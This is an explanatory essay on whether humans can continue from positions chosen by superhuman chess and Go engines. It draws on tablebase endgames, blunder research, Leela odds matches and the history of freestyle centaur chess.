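# Can humans take over from superhuman game engines? Evidence from chess and Go

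## Game engines, and what it means to take over a position from one

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. The best engines have outplayed every human in chess since 2005 at the latest, and in Go since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Many people still play both games, and they use engines to prepare their openings and to check their games afterwards. So players often have to find the next move alone in a position that a much stronger engine selected.

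Chess is a good game for studying this because so much of its play is recorded. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) uses chess for roughly this reason. People played over a billion games online in 2019, the servers stored every move and the time it took, and every player had a rating.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine combines search with evaluation. It searches through possible continuations, which consist of its own moves, the opponent's replies, and its answers to those replies. It then evaluates the board position at the end of each line by assigning it a number. From these numbers it works backwards using a method called minimax, which assumes that White always picks the move that leads to the highest number and Black the move that leads to the lowest.

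Even at millions of positions per second, plain minimax would get perhaps eight or ten half-moves deep, because White has 20 legal moves in the starting position and both sides usually have more later on. Stockfish, the free, volunteer-written program that usually wins the engine championships, searches further by being selective. According to the project's FAQ, it drops most continuations that look bad, searches other doubtful ones to a shallower depth, and follows important moves such as checks deeper than the rest. At a nominal depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. This gives some 600 million positions (1.5^50), whereas 30 moves at every step would give a number with 74 digits. Because of this selectivity, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

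When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described Stockfish, it still evaluated positions using rules in which human experts had assigned values to the pieces and their placement relative to each other. The developers removed the last of those rules in Stockfish 16.1, and a neural network now does all of the evaluation.

Neural networks came into chess and Go through self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, starts with the rules and an untrained network, and plays against itself. For any position, the network gives a value (roughly, who is going to win) and a policy (which moves deserve a look). A search that samples the promising lines uses both to pick moves. Training then adjusts the network to predict the results of the games and the moves the search preferred, and the improved network plays another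 round. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source version of AlphaZero for chess. KataGo is an open-source Go engine that also learned by self-play.

The two kinds of chess engine have since converged. The developers of Stockfish 18 set up their training to use over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and for Stockfish 19, the newest release, they used hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored. Very little of a modern engine's evaluation comes from human games.

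Maia is the exception. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained an AlphaZero-type network on human games from the website Lichess to predict the move a person would make, without using search. They built nine versions, for players rated from 1100 to 1900, and each best predicts players rated near those it was trained on. Researchers use Maia as a stand-in for human players when they need thousands of games and can't get people to play them.

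Weakening a normal engine doesn't make it play like a human, because its mistakes aren't the ones people make. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish's search depth, they found that the stronger versions predicted human moves better at almost every level of human skill, even for weak players. Maia is also an imperfect stand-in for human players. It learned from amateurs in fairly quick online games, so it is a better model of a hobby player with ten minutes on the clock than of a grandmaster with two hours.

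### How strong engines are

Players measure strength on the Elo scale, which has its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a player's expected score is the average of these. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's (d is negative if it is below), then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76. TechSpot puts modern Stockfish at around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, by most accounts the best human player in history. With d = −800, the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^2) = 1/101, or about 0.01, which is equivalent to about one draw in fifty games.

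That number is somewhat doubtful. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 1000 points to everybody's rating would change none of its predictions. A rating therefore means something only within a pool of players who have played each other, and humans mostly play humans while engines mostly play engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 points on one list and 3829 on another, each for a different variant of chess. The formula would predict a score of 82 to 18 in a hundred-game match between players with those ratings, even though both ratings belong to the same program.

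The Stockfish FAQ therefore calls it almost impossible to rate the program on the human scale, because a human would first have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. But its developers say that Stockfish 18 is better than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and that it searches over 500 million positions per second on the best machines. Version 19 gained up to 44 more points in tests against version 18. The 0.01 figure is good enough as an order of magnitude.

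### One position, two values

An engine's evaluation of a position forecasts how the game would go if engines played both sides. Minimax assumes that both sides always play the best available move, and Leela's network learned its values from games Leela played against itself. Stockfish's developers fitted its evaluation scale to games of Stockfish against Stockfish, at 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move, so that an evaluation of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning such a game. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the real chance depends on the opponent, and a player could win even from a position with a negative evaluation if the opponent is weak.

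The forecast no longer applies when a different player has to continue. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) write in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that people commonly play a move because an engine recommended it, then find that they can't follow it up. Commentators call moves that only a computer would make "engine moves". Such a move may leave a weaker player in a position where a good continuation exists but they can't find it. Hamade and colleagues built engines that avoid this, which they call skill-compatible. TechSpot reports a similar complaint about preparation from the German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson. He says players keep pressing the spacebar to get the engine's top move, and look very strong until the opponent leaves the prepared line. Then they can lose without understanding why.

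Conversely, a move that would hurt a player against an engine can help against a human. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, the 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu chose an opening move that engines had long rated as inferior. His opponent had to start thinking for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. One game proves very little, but the reasoning is sound.

To put this in numbers, take a position s and a fixed opponent. Let E(s) be the expected score if the engine plays on, and H(s) the expected score if the human plays on. The handover, the moment when the human takes over the choice of moves, then costs

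handover loss = E(s) − H(s)

The handover loss depends on who the human is, who the opponent is, and how much time is left on the clock. A good deal of it comes from the gap in skill between the engine and the human, not from the position. In a level position against an opponent as strong as the engine, the engine scores 0.5 on average and a human 800 rating points weaker scores 0.01, so the loss is 0.49 even though nobody has played a strange move. If the opponent is only as strong as the human, the engine would score 0.99 and the human 0.5, so the loss is again 0.49. Whether the engine's choice of position did any harm depends on how the loss varies across the positions it could have chosen.

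### A worked example

Suppose an engine can steer the game into one of two positions. Position A is a win, but only for a player who finds six forced moves in a row. Any other move at any of those turns loses. Position B is a solid advantage in which many moves are good enough. It is worth 0.75 to the engine and 0.65 to the human.

The human finds each of the six forced moves in A with probability 0.8, so the chance of finding all six is 0.8^6, or about 0.26.

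| Position | Engine plays on | Human plays on | Handover loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

An engine that is going to finish the game itself should pick A, and a normal engine will. Now let p be the probability that the human takes over as soon as the position is on the board. The two positions are then worth

A: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.262 = 1 − 0.738p

B: (1 − p) × 0.75 + p × 0.65 = 0.75 − 0.10p

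B is the better choice when

0.75 − 0.10p > 1 − 0.738p

0.638p > 0.25

p > 0.39

So if p, the chance of a handover, is above roughly 39%, the engine should give up the certain win and take the modest advantage. For any two such positions, the threshold is the difference between the engine's values (here 0.25) divided by the difference between the handover losses (here 0.638). A standard engine calculates neither the human's values nor p, so it will choose A even when a handover is certain.

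These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the human finds each move with a probability of 0.9, A is worth 0.53 to them and the threshold rises to 0.68. At about 0.93 per move the conflict disappears, because A is then as good as B even for the human. But even a skilled player can easily fail in a longer sequence. Someone who finds each forced move with a probability of 0.95 has only a 0.36 probability of finding twenty in a row.

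The most questionable assumption is that the six moves are independent. A player who understands the idea behind the first move will often see the rest. In the extreme case, where the human sees either all six or none, A is worth 0.8 to them and is the right choice whatever p is. How bad the engine's choice is depends on whether the moves in its winning line are connected in a way that a human can understand, which we can't determine by arithmetic.

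The handover also doesn't have to happen all at once. Hamade and colleagues used a coin flip before every move to choose whether the strong or the weak partner would play it. Each forced move in A is then found with a probability of 0.9, the average of the strong partner's 1 and the weak partner's 0.8. The whole sequence works 53% of the time, which is still less than the human could get from B without help.

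### Walking along a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give a simple example of the same effect in their textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. A walker has to cross a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The walker loses 1 point for every step. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. It usually takes the step it currently rates best, but one time in ten it takes a random one.

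Sutton and Barto compare two ways of learning the route. Q-learning rates each step as if the walker will always take the best possible step next, and it learns the shortest route, which runs right along the edge and takes 13 steps. Sarsa rates each step by what the walker actually does next, including random steps, and it learns a longer route that stays away from the drop. The route along the top row takes 17 steps.

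While the random steps continue, Sarsa earns more. On each square along the edge, the probability of a random step downwards is 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. Over ten squares, that means a fall on roughly one trip in five. Each fall loses 100 points, while the edge route saves only four steps. If the random steps gradually die out, both methods end up on the edge, which is then the best route.

Q-learning gives every square the value it would have for a perfect walker, which is the same mistake, if it is one, that the engine makes with position A. The random steps correspond to the human who may take over at any moment. The comparison isn't exact, because the walker slips equally often everywhere, whereas a human goes wrong more often when the right move is hard to see. The choice of position therefore matters more in chess, because it affects how likely a mistake is as well as how much harm it does.

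### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about humans and engines often slide between three different questions.

A centaur is a team in which a human consults engines and makes the final choice. To find out whether the human adds anything, we compare the team's results with those of each member alone. Augmentation means that the team beats the human alone, and synergy means that it beats its stronger member alone. A human who adds nothing to the team can still be able to take over from the engine. In position B, the human scores 0.65 where the engine would score 0.75, which is still a good result even though the human may have nothing to teach the engine.

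Testing whether humans keep their own skill when they rely so much on engines requires comparing how well people played without help before and after engines arrived. Finding that they had kept their skill wouldn't settle whether they can take over from an engine either. Players could be better than ever in positions that humans reach on their own and still be helpless in position A.

Direct evidence on whether humans can play on from engine-chosen positions would come from comparing their results in those positions with their results, against equally strong opponents, in positions that the engine rates just as highly but that arose in ordinary human games. Without this comparison, the ordinary gap in skill (0.49 in the level position above) would look like damage from the engine's choice of moves.

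## Humans playing won positions against perfect or far stronger opponents

To measure a handover loss, we need to know the position's value before the human took over. For most chess positions, we have only an engine's estimate. For endings with very few pieces, we know the exact value because computers have worked out the result of every such position under perfect play. If a player doesn't win one of these endings from a won position, the failure is due entirely to the player's mistakes.

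### Walter Browne against the queen-and-rook table

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories showed an early machine of this kind in Toronto in 1977. It played only one ending, king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing it, so he had the machine work out what to do in each of the four million possible positions and store the answers in a look-up table (Michie, *Human Window on the World*, 1985). Chess players now call such a table a tablebase.

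The computer builds a tablebase backwards. If White has the queen, it starts with the positions where Black is checkmated or has lost the rook. Any position where White can move into one of these is a win in one. A position with Black to move is lost if every legal move leads to a position that White wins, and Black's best move is the one that holds out longest. The computer repeats these two steps until it finds no more won or lost positions. The tablebase then contains the result of every position and the number of moves to the end. A program that defends from it always picks the move that delays the end the most.

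ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, an eyewitness account, recalls top players calling the ending of queen against rook easy and then repeatedly failing to win it. The newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess* gives a plausible reason, which is that the ending often looks easy in tournaments because the defender doesn't know how to make it difficult. One difficult defence puts the rook on the third rank from the edge, with its own king behind it and the attacking king on the other side. In a well-known example, the quickest win starts with the queen moving from an aggressive square on the seventh rank to one nearer the middle, a move most people wouldn't consider.

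In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which defended with the rook, using the table. With perfect play Browne needed 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate, the most that any winning position in this ending requires. He had 50 moves, because under the fifty-move rule a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 45 moves he saw that he wouldn't finish in time and agreed to a draw. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer chess*, he was then 17 moves from checkmate and slightly fewer from winning the rook.

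Against perfect defence, even a perfect move brings the win only one move closer. Browne started 31 moves from winning the rook, and when he stopped he was still between 6 and 16 moves away (at least 6 because he couldn't win it in the remaining five). His 45 moves therefore made as much progress as 15 to 25 perfect ones.

But he never made a move that turned the win into a draw. The final position was still winning, and a perfect defender would have held the draw once he allowed it. His mistake was failing to make progress. Without the fifty-move rule this would only have delayed his win, but under the rule the game was drawn.

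Browne then studied the ending and tried again from a different position, a week later in *Computer chess* and later the same month in other accounts. This one was a win in 30 moves. He captured the rook on move 50, the last one he was allowed, so he had 20 moves to spare and used all of them. DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, attributes the win to a repeated zugzwang over the last 16 moves. (Zugzwang is a position in which a player would be fine if they could pass, but every move they can make does harm.)

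Playing the table's moves would have scored 1 from both starting positions. Browne scored 0.5 and then 1, so his average loss was 0.25. Two games are too few for a reliable average, but the improvement is interesting because it came from learning this ending. Browne can hardly have become a much better chess player in a few weeks.

Elite grandmasters have also failed in this way against each other. In 2001, Peter Svidler had a queen against Boris Gelfand's rook in a position he could have won in 13 moves, but the game ended in a draw under the fifty-move rule. Alexander Morozevich reached the same position with the colours reversed against Dmitry Jakovenko in 2006 and also failed to win. By then, the solution to this ending had been available for over twenty years.

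### Michie's human window

A person cannot use either of the two simple ways to play queen against rook perfectly, which are memorising the table and calculating every line from the rules alone. Just reading the table's four million entries, at one per second for eight hours a day, would take 139 days. In a 31-move win, White moves 31 times and Black 30 times, so with just ten choices per turn there are 10^61 lines to check.

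People fall in between, relying on a moderate stock of patterns and a little calculation. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, called this middle region the human window. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* describes it as a trade-off between time and space, in which a player who stores more has to calculate less. The paper treats the window as a hint about what internal representations a machine would need for them to count as equivalent to human thought.

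Queen against rook is simple enough for humans to learn, but only just. White, who has the queen, drives Black's rook back from a defence on the fourth rank to one on the third and then the second, until the pieces reach a position that the French player Philidor published in 1777. If Black has to move, the rook must leave its king, and the queen soon wins it with a fork, a check that also attacks the rook. If White has to move, the queen returns to its starting square in three moves, which leaves the same position with Black to move. A player who understands this idea can use it in place of a huge number of table entries.

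Thompson's later table for two bishops against a knight was a harder test. Since 1851, when Kling and Horwitz published a defensive set-up for the knight, players had believed that the defender could hold. The table showed that the bishops win, but the win can take 66 moves. A. J. Roycroft, a British expert on endgame compositions, studied this ending using the database and tried to win positions against it. He seems never to have mastered the ending. Unlike Browne, he had far more than a few weeks and could look up the best move in any position, but looking up moves doesn't reveal the idea that connects them.

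Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, called such cases "ultra-complex" domains, in which even experts have no effective concepts. Some chess endgames are much harder than two bishops against a knight. With queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight, the longest forced checkmates take 545 moves.

Michie concluded that machine skill should stay within what humans can follow. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) had already listed the usual aims of machine learning, which were to make information more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper or faster to deliver, and added that the user should be able to understand it. For someone who may have to take over, this last aim is the important one. How much a program loses by playing in a way humans can follow depends on the ending. With queen against rook, a program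 that uses Philidor's method takes a few more moves but still wins. With two bishops against a knight, a program limited to what a human can follow might fail to win, since no human is known to have a reliable method.

### Where players go wrong when the right answer is known

Browne's two games and Roycroft's trials are tiny samples. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) applied the same idea to millions of moves in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They took about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players, and selected every position with at most six pieces on the board, kings included. A tablebase gave them the true value of each position and of each legal move. They dropped positions that were already lost, since no move could make the result worse. This left 24.6 million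 decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by masters.

They define a blunder as a move that, under perfect play, turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. By this definition, Browne made no blunders in his first game. The definition is clear, but it misses players who keep a won position without making progress toward winning.

Let n be the number of legal moves in a position and b the number of those that are blunders. The blunder potential is

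β = b / n

which is the probability that a player who picks a legal move at random will blunder.

For example, White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. The white king blocks the pawn and can't go to d7, e7 or f7, which are next to the black king, so White has four legal moves. If the king moves to d6 or f6, it still guards the squares that the pawn has to cross, and White wins. If it moves back to d5 or f5, the black king gets in front of the pawn and Black can draw. So n = 4, b = 2 and β = 0.5.

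Real players do better than random, of course. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model roughly fits how much better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. Then

probability of a blunder = b / (c(n − b) + b)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the masters. In the pawn ending above, that gives 2/32, or about 6%, for an amateur and 2/202, or about 1%, for a master. Both figures are probably too high for this position, because it appears in beginners' endgame books and β counts moves without regard to which ones a player has seen before.

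In a position with 20 legal moves of which only one keeps the win, the model predicts that amateurs go wrong 56% of the time (19/34) and masters 16% (19/119). A master would find six such moves in a row with probability 0.84^6, or about 0.35. The invented example of the six forced moves assumed 0.8 per move, which wasn't unreasonable for a strong human. But the model only describes averages over ordinary endings, and "only moves" include plenty of obvious ones, such as taking back a piece.

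#### Position, skill and time

Anderson and colleagues then compared the effect of the position with the effects of rating and clock time. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, a 0.2 increase in β raised the blunder rate by more than a 600-point increase in rating lowered it. Masters rated 2700 blundered more often at β = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at β = 0.3. In games that allowed each player three minutes in total, players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than players who had over a minute left but faced a β that was 0.2 higher.

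To see how well each factor predicts errors, the researchers built a set of 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders, and trained a program to predict whether each decision was a blunder. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the program knew | Share it got right |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
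| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| All of these together | 75% |

Once the program was given the difficulty of the position, ratings and time added nothing. In the masters' games, which had no clock records, the program reached 77%, again using only the position.

This result is striking, but it depends partly on the sample, because how well a factor predicts depends on how much it varies. Blunder potential ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, while most of the amateurs were within several hundred rating points of each other. If half the players had been Stockfish, ratings would have predicted blunders very well. Anderson and colleagues also compared players facing the exact same position, using the 25 positions with over 500 blunders each. There, the player's rating alone correctly predicted whether they would blunder 62% of the time.

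Small differences per move also add up over a game. A player who blunders on 2% of moves has a 45% chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder (0.98^40), while a player who blunders on 4% has a 20% chance. So skill can decide most games even if it barely helps predict whether the next move will be a blunder.

Whoever arranges a handover can look for a better player or add time to the clock, but the engine chooses the position. In these endings, a better player or more time would not have made up for a much more dangerous position.

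In a few very common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues couldn't explain this as clever play, because the player had a forced win and could at worst draw, and so had no reason to give up the win. Perhaps the stronger players follow a habit that usually works.

Chess players have a decent sense of where blunders are likely. Anderson and colleagues put pairs of positions on a website and asked visitors from chess forums in which of the two White had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and got 69% right. A program that relied mostly on β and had no other chess knowledge got 79% right on the same task.

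### A piece ahead against Leela

A tablebase defends a lost position by delaying the end as long as possible. Two moves can lead to positions with the same value under perfect play even though one is far harder for a human to handle, and the tablebase distinguishes between them only by how many moves remain. The engines that now play odds games against masters exploit that difference in difficulty.

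In an odds game the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. No tablebase covers a full board, so the starting position hasn't been proven to be a win, but no strong player doubts that an extra knight or rook wins with good play. The Leela project runs several bots for such games on the website Lichess, using a neural network trained to play a piece down.

Leela Chess Zero's knight-odds bot played Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster, in December 2024. According to Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, the match started at 10 minutes per player plus 5 seconds per move, Liang could ask for a different time limit after every two games, and the first to six wins would take the match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven. He lost six and drew four of the ten games played at 3 minutes plus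 2 seconds per move, and won one and drew three of the other four.

Hikaru Nakamura did worse. In May 2025, when he was number two in the world, he played 16 games against LeelaKnightOdds at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds with an extra knight, as Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). The Spectator's *Man and machine* gives the score as 14–2 to the bot. Nakamura won only the first game. He had planned to play only three games, and he talked while playing, so a more serious attempt might have gone somewhat better.

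Nakamura later played Leela again with an extra rook. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura lost 9.5 to 4.5 at the same speed, although he had White in eight of the fourteen games. He had expected the bigger handicap to help more. Before these two matches, he had drawn a match with an extra queen at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz.

Blitz is a poor test of what a person can do with time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the best evidence from slow games, a one-day event on 29 November 2025. Nineteen players at a chess club each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed on home computers, with up to twelve games running at once on one graphics card. In the 31 games where the humans had an extra rook, they won 5, drew 8 and lost 18.

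| Human's lead | Time per player | Human side | Games | Human's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 16 | 0.13 |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Liang | 10 | 0.20 |
| Knight | other time limits, initially 10 min + 5 s | Liang | 4 | 0.63 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 14 | 0.32 |
| Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 59 | 0.25 |
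| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 31 | 0.29 |
| Knight | 90 min + 30 s | two Jerusalem players | 2 | 0.00 |
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s | Jerusalem players | 5 | 0.50 |

The averages are calculated from the reported scores. The 59 blitz games were played from February 2025 onwards and may include Nakamura's 14 games. One of the three draws at two-knight odds came from a computer crash.

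Thinking time makes a large difference. With an extra rook, amateurs and lesser masters in slow games did slightly better than top grandmasters in blitz, although the grandmasters were rated about 550 points higher. Leela Chess Zero's estimate of the gap in quality between slow games and blitz is about 600 points, compared with the usual estimate of 500. Time on the clock predicted almost nothing in the endgame data, but those players all had three minutes or less for the game and faced only a handful of pieces. A player with an hour left has much more to find on a crowded board. The endgame test also measured only one move at a time.

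#### How large a lead is enough

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human with an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400 to score 50% against its engine in slow games. That is the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. With an extra knight, the human needs about 2600, the rating of a strong grandmaster. The project suggests a rating near 2000 for two extra knights, at least for established adults. In blitz, a human with an extra queen needs to be close to international master strength to break even.

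Breaking even is a poor result from a won position, though. If keeping the lead means scoring about 0.9, a player needs another 400 points on the ordinary Elo curve. With an extra rook in a slow game, that means a rating of about 2800, and Anderson and colleagues note that there are generally fewer than five such people in the world. With an extra knight, it means 3000, which no human has ever reached. So for nearly everybody, an extra rook isn't enough to hold on to the win reliably, even in a slow game.

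These numbers are rough. They come from the bots' developers, and the knight figure for slow games is based partly on two games in Jerusalem. Twelve of the 17 players with an extra rook were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings, so the break-even point may be higher than 2400. The Elo curve may not fit odds games well either. Leela performed at a level of 2321 against the whole field and 2417 against the titled players. The developers say this is because the bot assumes an opponent good enough to score 50%, so when the opening goes badly it readily allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players take but stronger players decline.

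The Leela Chess Zero project checked the games using Lichess's accuracy score, a percentage that falls as a player's moves give away more according to Stockfish. Nobody won with less than 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Few of the losing moves were obvious blunders. The bot kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by the human made the game close. It then usually won through the human's further small errors. The five human winners simplified into winning endgames, where less could go wrong.

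The team has since tried larger handicaps. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) described a $300 prize for beating a bot that gives up its queen for a knight. The prize would go to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. A public challenge at two-knight odds followed.

### What the opponent adds

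All these humans faced opponents who almost never gave back an advantage, which is a severe condition. Suppose a player with a won position slips on 2% of moves and needs 40 moves to finish. Against a perfect opponent, the chance of keeping the win is 45%. If the opponent fails to exploit one slip in three, the chance rises to about 58%. Anderson and colleagues point out that a blunder often leads to a position where the opponent can easily go wrong in turn, which restores the original result. A club player who takes over from an engine against another club player will often get such second chances. Someone who takes over a railway timetable from a computer may have no opponent at all, and certainly not one trying to confuse them.

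The odds games also favor the human because the advantage is easy to understand. Anyone who plays chess knows roughly what to do with an extra rook, which is to exchange pieces, avoid complications, and win the endgame. But someone who takes over a winning position that an engine chose may first have to work out what the advantage is.

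## The rise and decline of human–engine teams in chess

A player who can keep consulting the engine doesn't have to work out alone what an advantage consists of. From 1998, chess players held events for such human–engine teams, called centaurs. For some years these teams were probably the strongest chess players in the world. Engines have since improved so much that it is hard to tell whether the human adds anything.

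### Kasparov's Advanced Chess

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he introduced Advanced Chess, in which each player can consult a computer during the game. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, describe the idea as a division of labour in which the engine would calculate tactics and check for errors while the human supplied plans and judgement.

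Kasparov played a match with computer assistance against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. According to the web page *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, the match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had earlier beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. This is probably because Kasparov was better at calculating and the computers took that advantage away, but six games are weak evidence.

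Both players had a computer, so the match couldn't show whether a centaur is better than a computer alone. To test that, let P(H) be the human's average score against some fixed set of opponents, P(A) the engine's score, and P(H + A) the team's score. Ciancarini and Pareschi then define

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose the human scores 0.10 alone, the engine scores 0.60 alone and the team scores 0.55. Augmentation, the team's gain over the human alone, is 0.45. Synergy, its gain over the better member alone, is −0.05, so the engine would do better without the human. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a meta-analysis of human–AI experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that, on average, teams showed augmentation but no synergy.

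### Two amateurs with three computers

Freestyle chess dropped the rule that limited a team to one player with one computer. A team could be any number of people and machines, or a machine alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Their time limits were 60 to 90 minutes per player plus 15 to 30 seconds per move, according to the computer scientist Ken Regan in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

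ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two copies of the engine Hydra, running on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals of the first tournament. A few days later, when four teams were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

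The winners turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified them as Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated just under 1400. They had used three ordinary computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters.

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they usually picked three or fewer candidates, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each analysed different lines, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged, and they had prepared their openings thoroughly.

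The decisive game of the final, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a partner, shows how much the preparation mattered. Stephen had tested their chosen line against the Sicilian Defence in hundreds of online engine games. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that he had found in a correspondence game, in a position that was fine for Black according to the opening books. By then they had two minutes more than at the start, because of the time added after each move, while Dobrov had used several minutes. On move 23 they rejected nearly every engine's first choice and played a queen move instead, because it forced Black to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. A few moves later Fritz still rated Black as slightly better, but White won.

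Kasparov drew the general lesson from the tournament that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", as quoted in *AI in Chess* (2026). More remarkably, he thought, this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for a general law. A single win decided the match against Dobrov, with the other three games drawn, and that win came largely from home preparation. The amateurs also described a game in which they were probably lost after one bad decision, and another in which they argued and missed the best continuation. The term "weak human" is also misleading, because these two had far more practice at running engines than most grandmasters did.

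But some evidence suggests that they weren't just lucky. Cramton qualified for the final of the eighth tournament under a different nickname, as ChessBase later reported. And in the third tournament, according to the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, few of the highest-rated chess players beat the specialists in computer-assisted play.

This skill would not have helped much in a handover, because Cramton and Stephen needed engines both to reach good positions and to play them. If someone had switched off all the computers in the middle of the final, a player rated 1685 would have had to continue against a grandmaster. The Elo formula gives such a player an expected score of about 0.01 against an opponent rated 2500.

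### What was left for the human to do

Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, lists the ways a human could still improve an engine's analysis. A player could decide how long to run the engine, compare several programs, or choose between moves that the engine rated as equal. The player could also decide whether the engine should search only one line or divide its search among several, and could enter moves by hand to make it search deeper in a critical line.

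A game from that tournament shows why this last technique works. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won with a queen check. Several engines gave the check a low value or evaluated the position as a draw, so he exchanged pieces and reached an equal ending. Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move. During that time, his opponent, William Fuller, noticed that his own engine, Komodo, was analyzing the check, and he saw how strong it was.

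Nickel reports that when the position was analyzed again afterwards on a four-core computer, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the winning move, and Houdini needed 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage for Black. The win depended on a rook sacrifice that brought a benefit only about ten moves later, so the engines had not searched it deeply enough. But when someone entered the check and the obvious next few moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. A human could help just by suspecting that the line deserved a closer look, even without seeing the winning idea.

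Günes had the final decision and wrongly trusted the engines this time. But if he had disregarded every evaluation of 0.00, he would have wasted time on positions that really were drawn, so the difficult part of being a centaur is knowing which evaluations to doubt.

Humans could contribute more in the opening, because they could choose it to suit a particular opponent. Alvin Alcala, who finished second in 2014, knew that one of his opponents was an engine playing automatically, and therefore predictable. According to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, he answered its French Defence by pushing his king's pawn on move three, because he thought this gave him a better chance of beating a machine than his other usual move.

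### Centaurs against engines playing alone

After 2005 the results became more mixed. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that the team Zor_champ won using the Hydra hardware that had failed in the first tournament. In the sixth, which had 112 participants, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the main tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*) but only sixth in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an international master, won the final.

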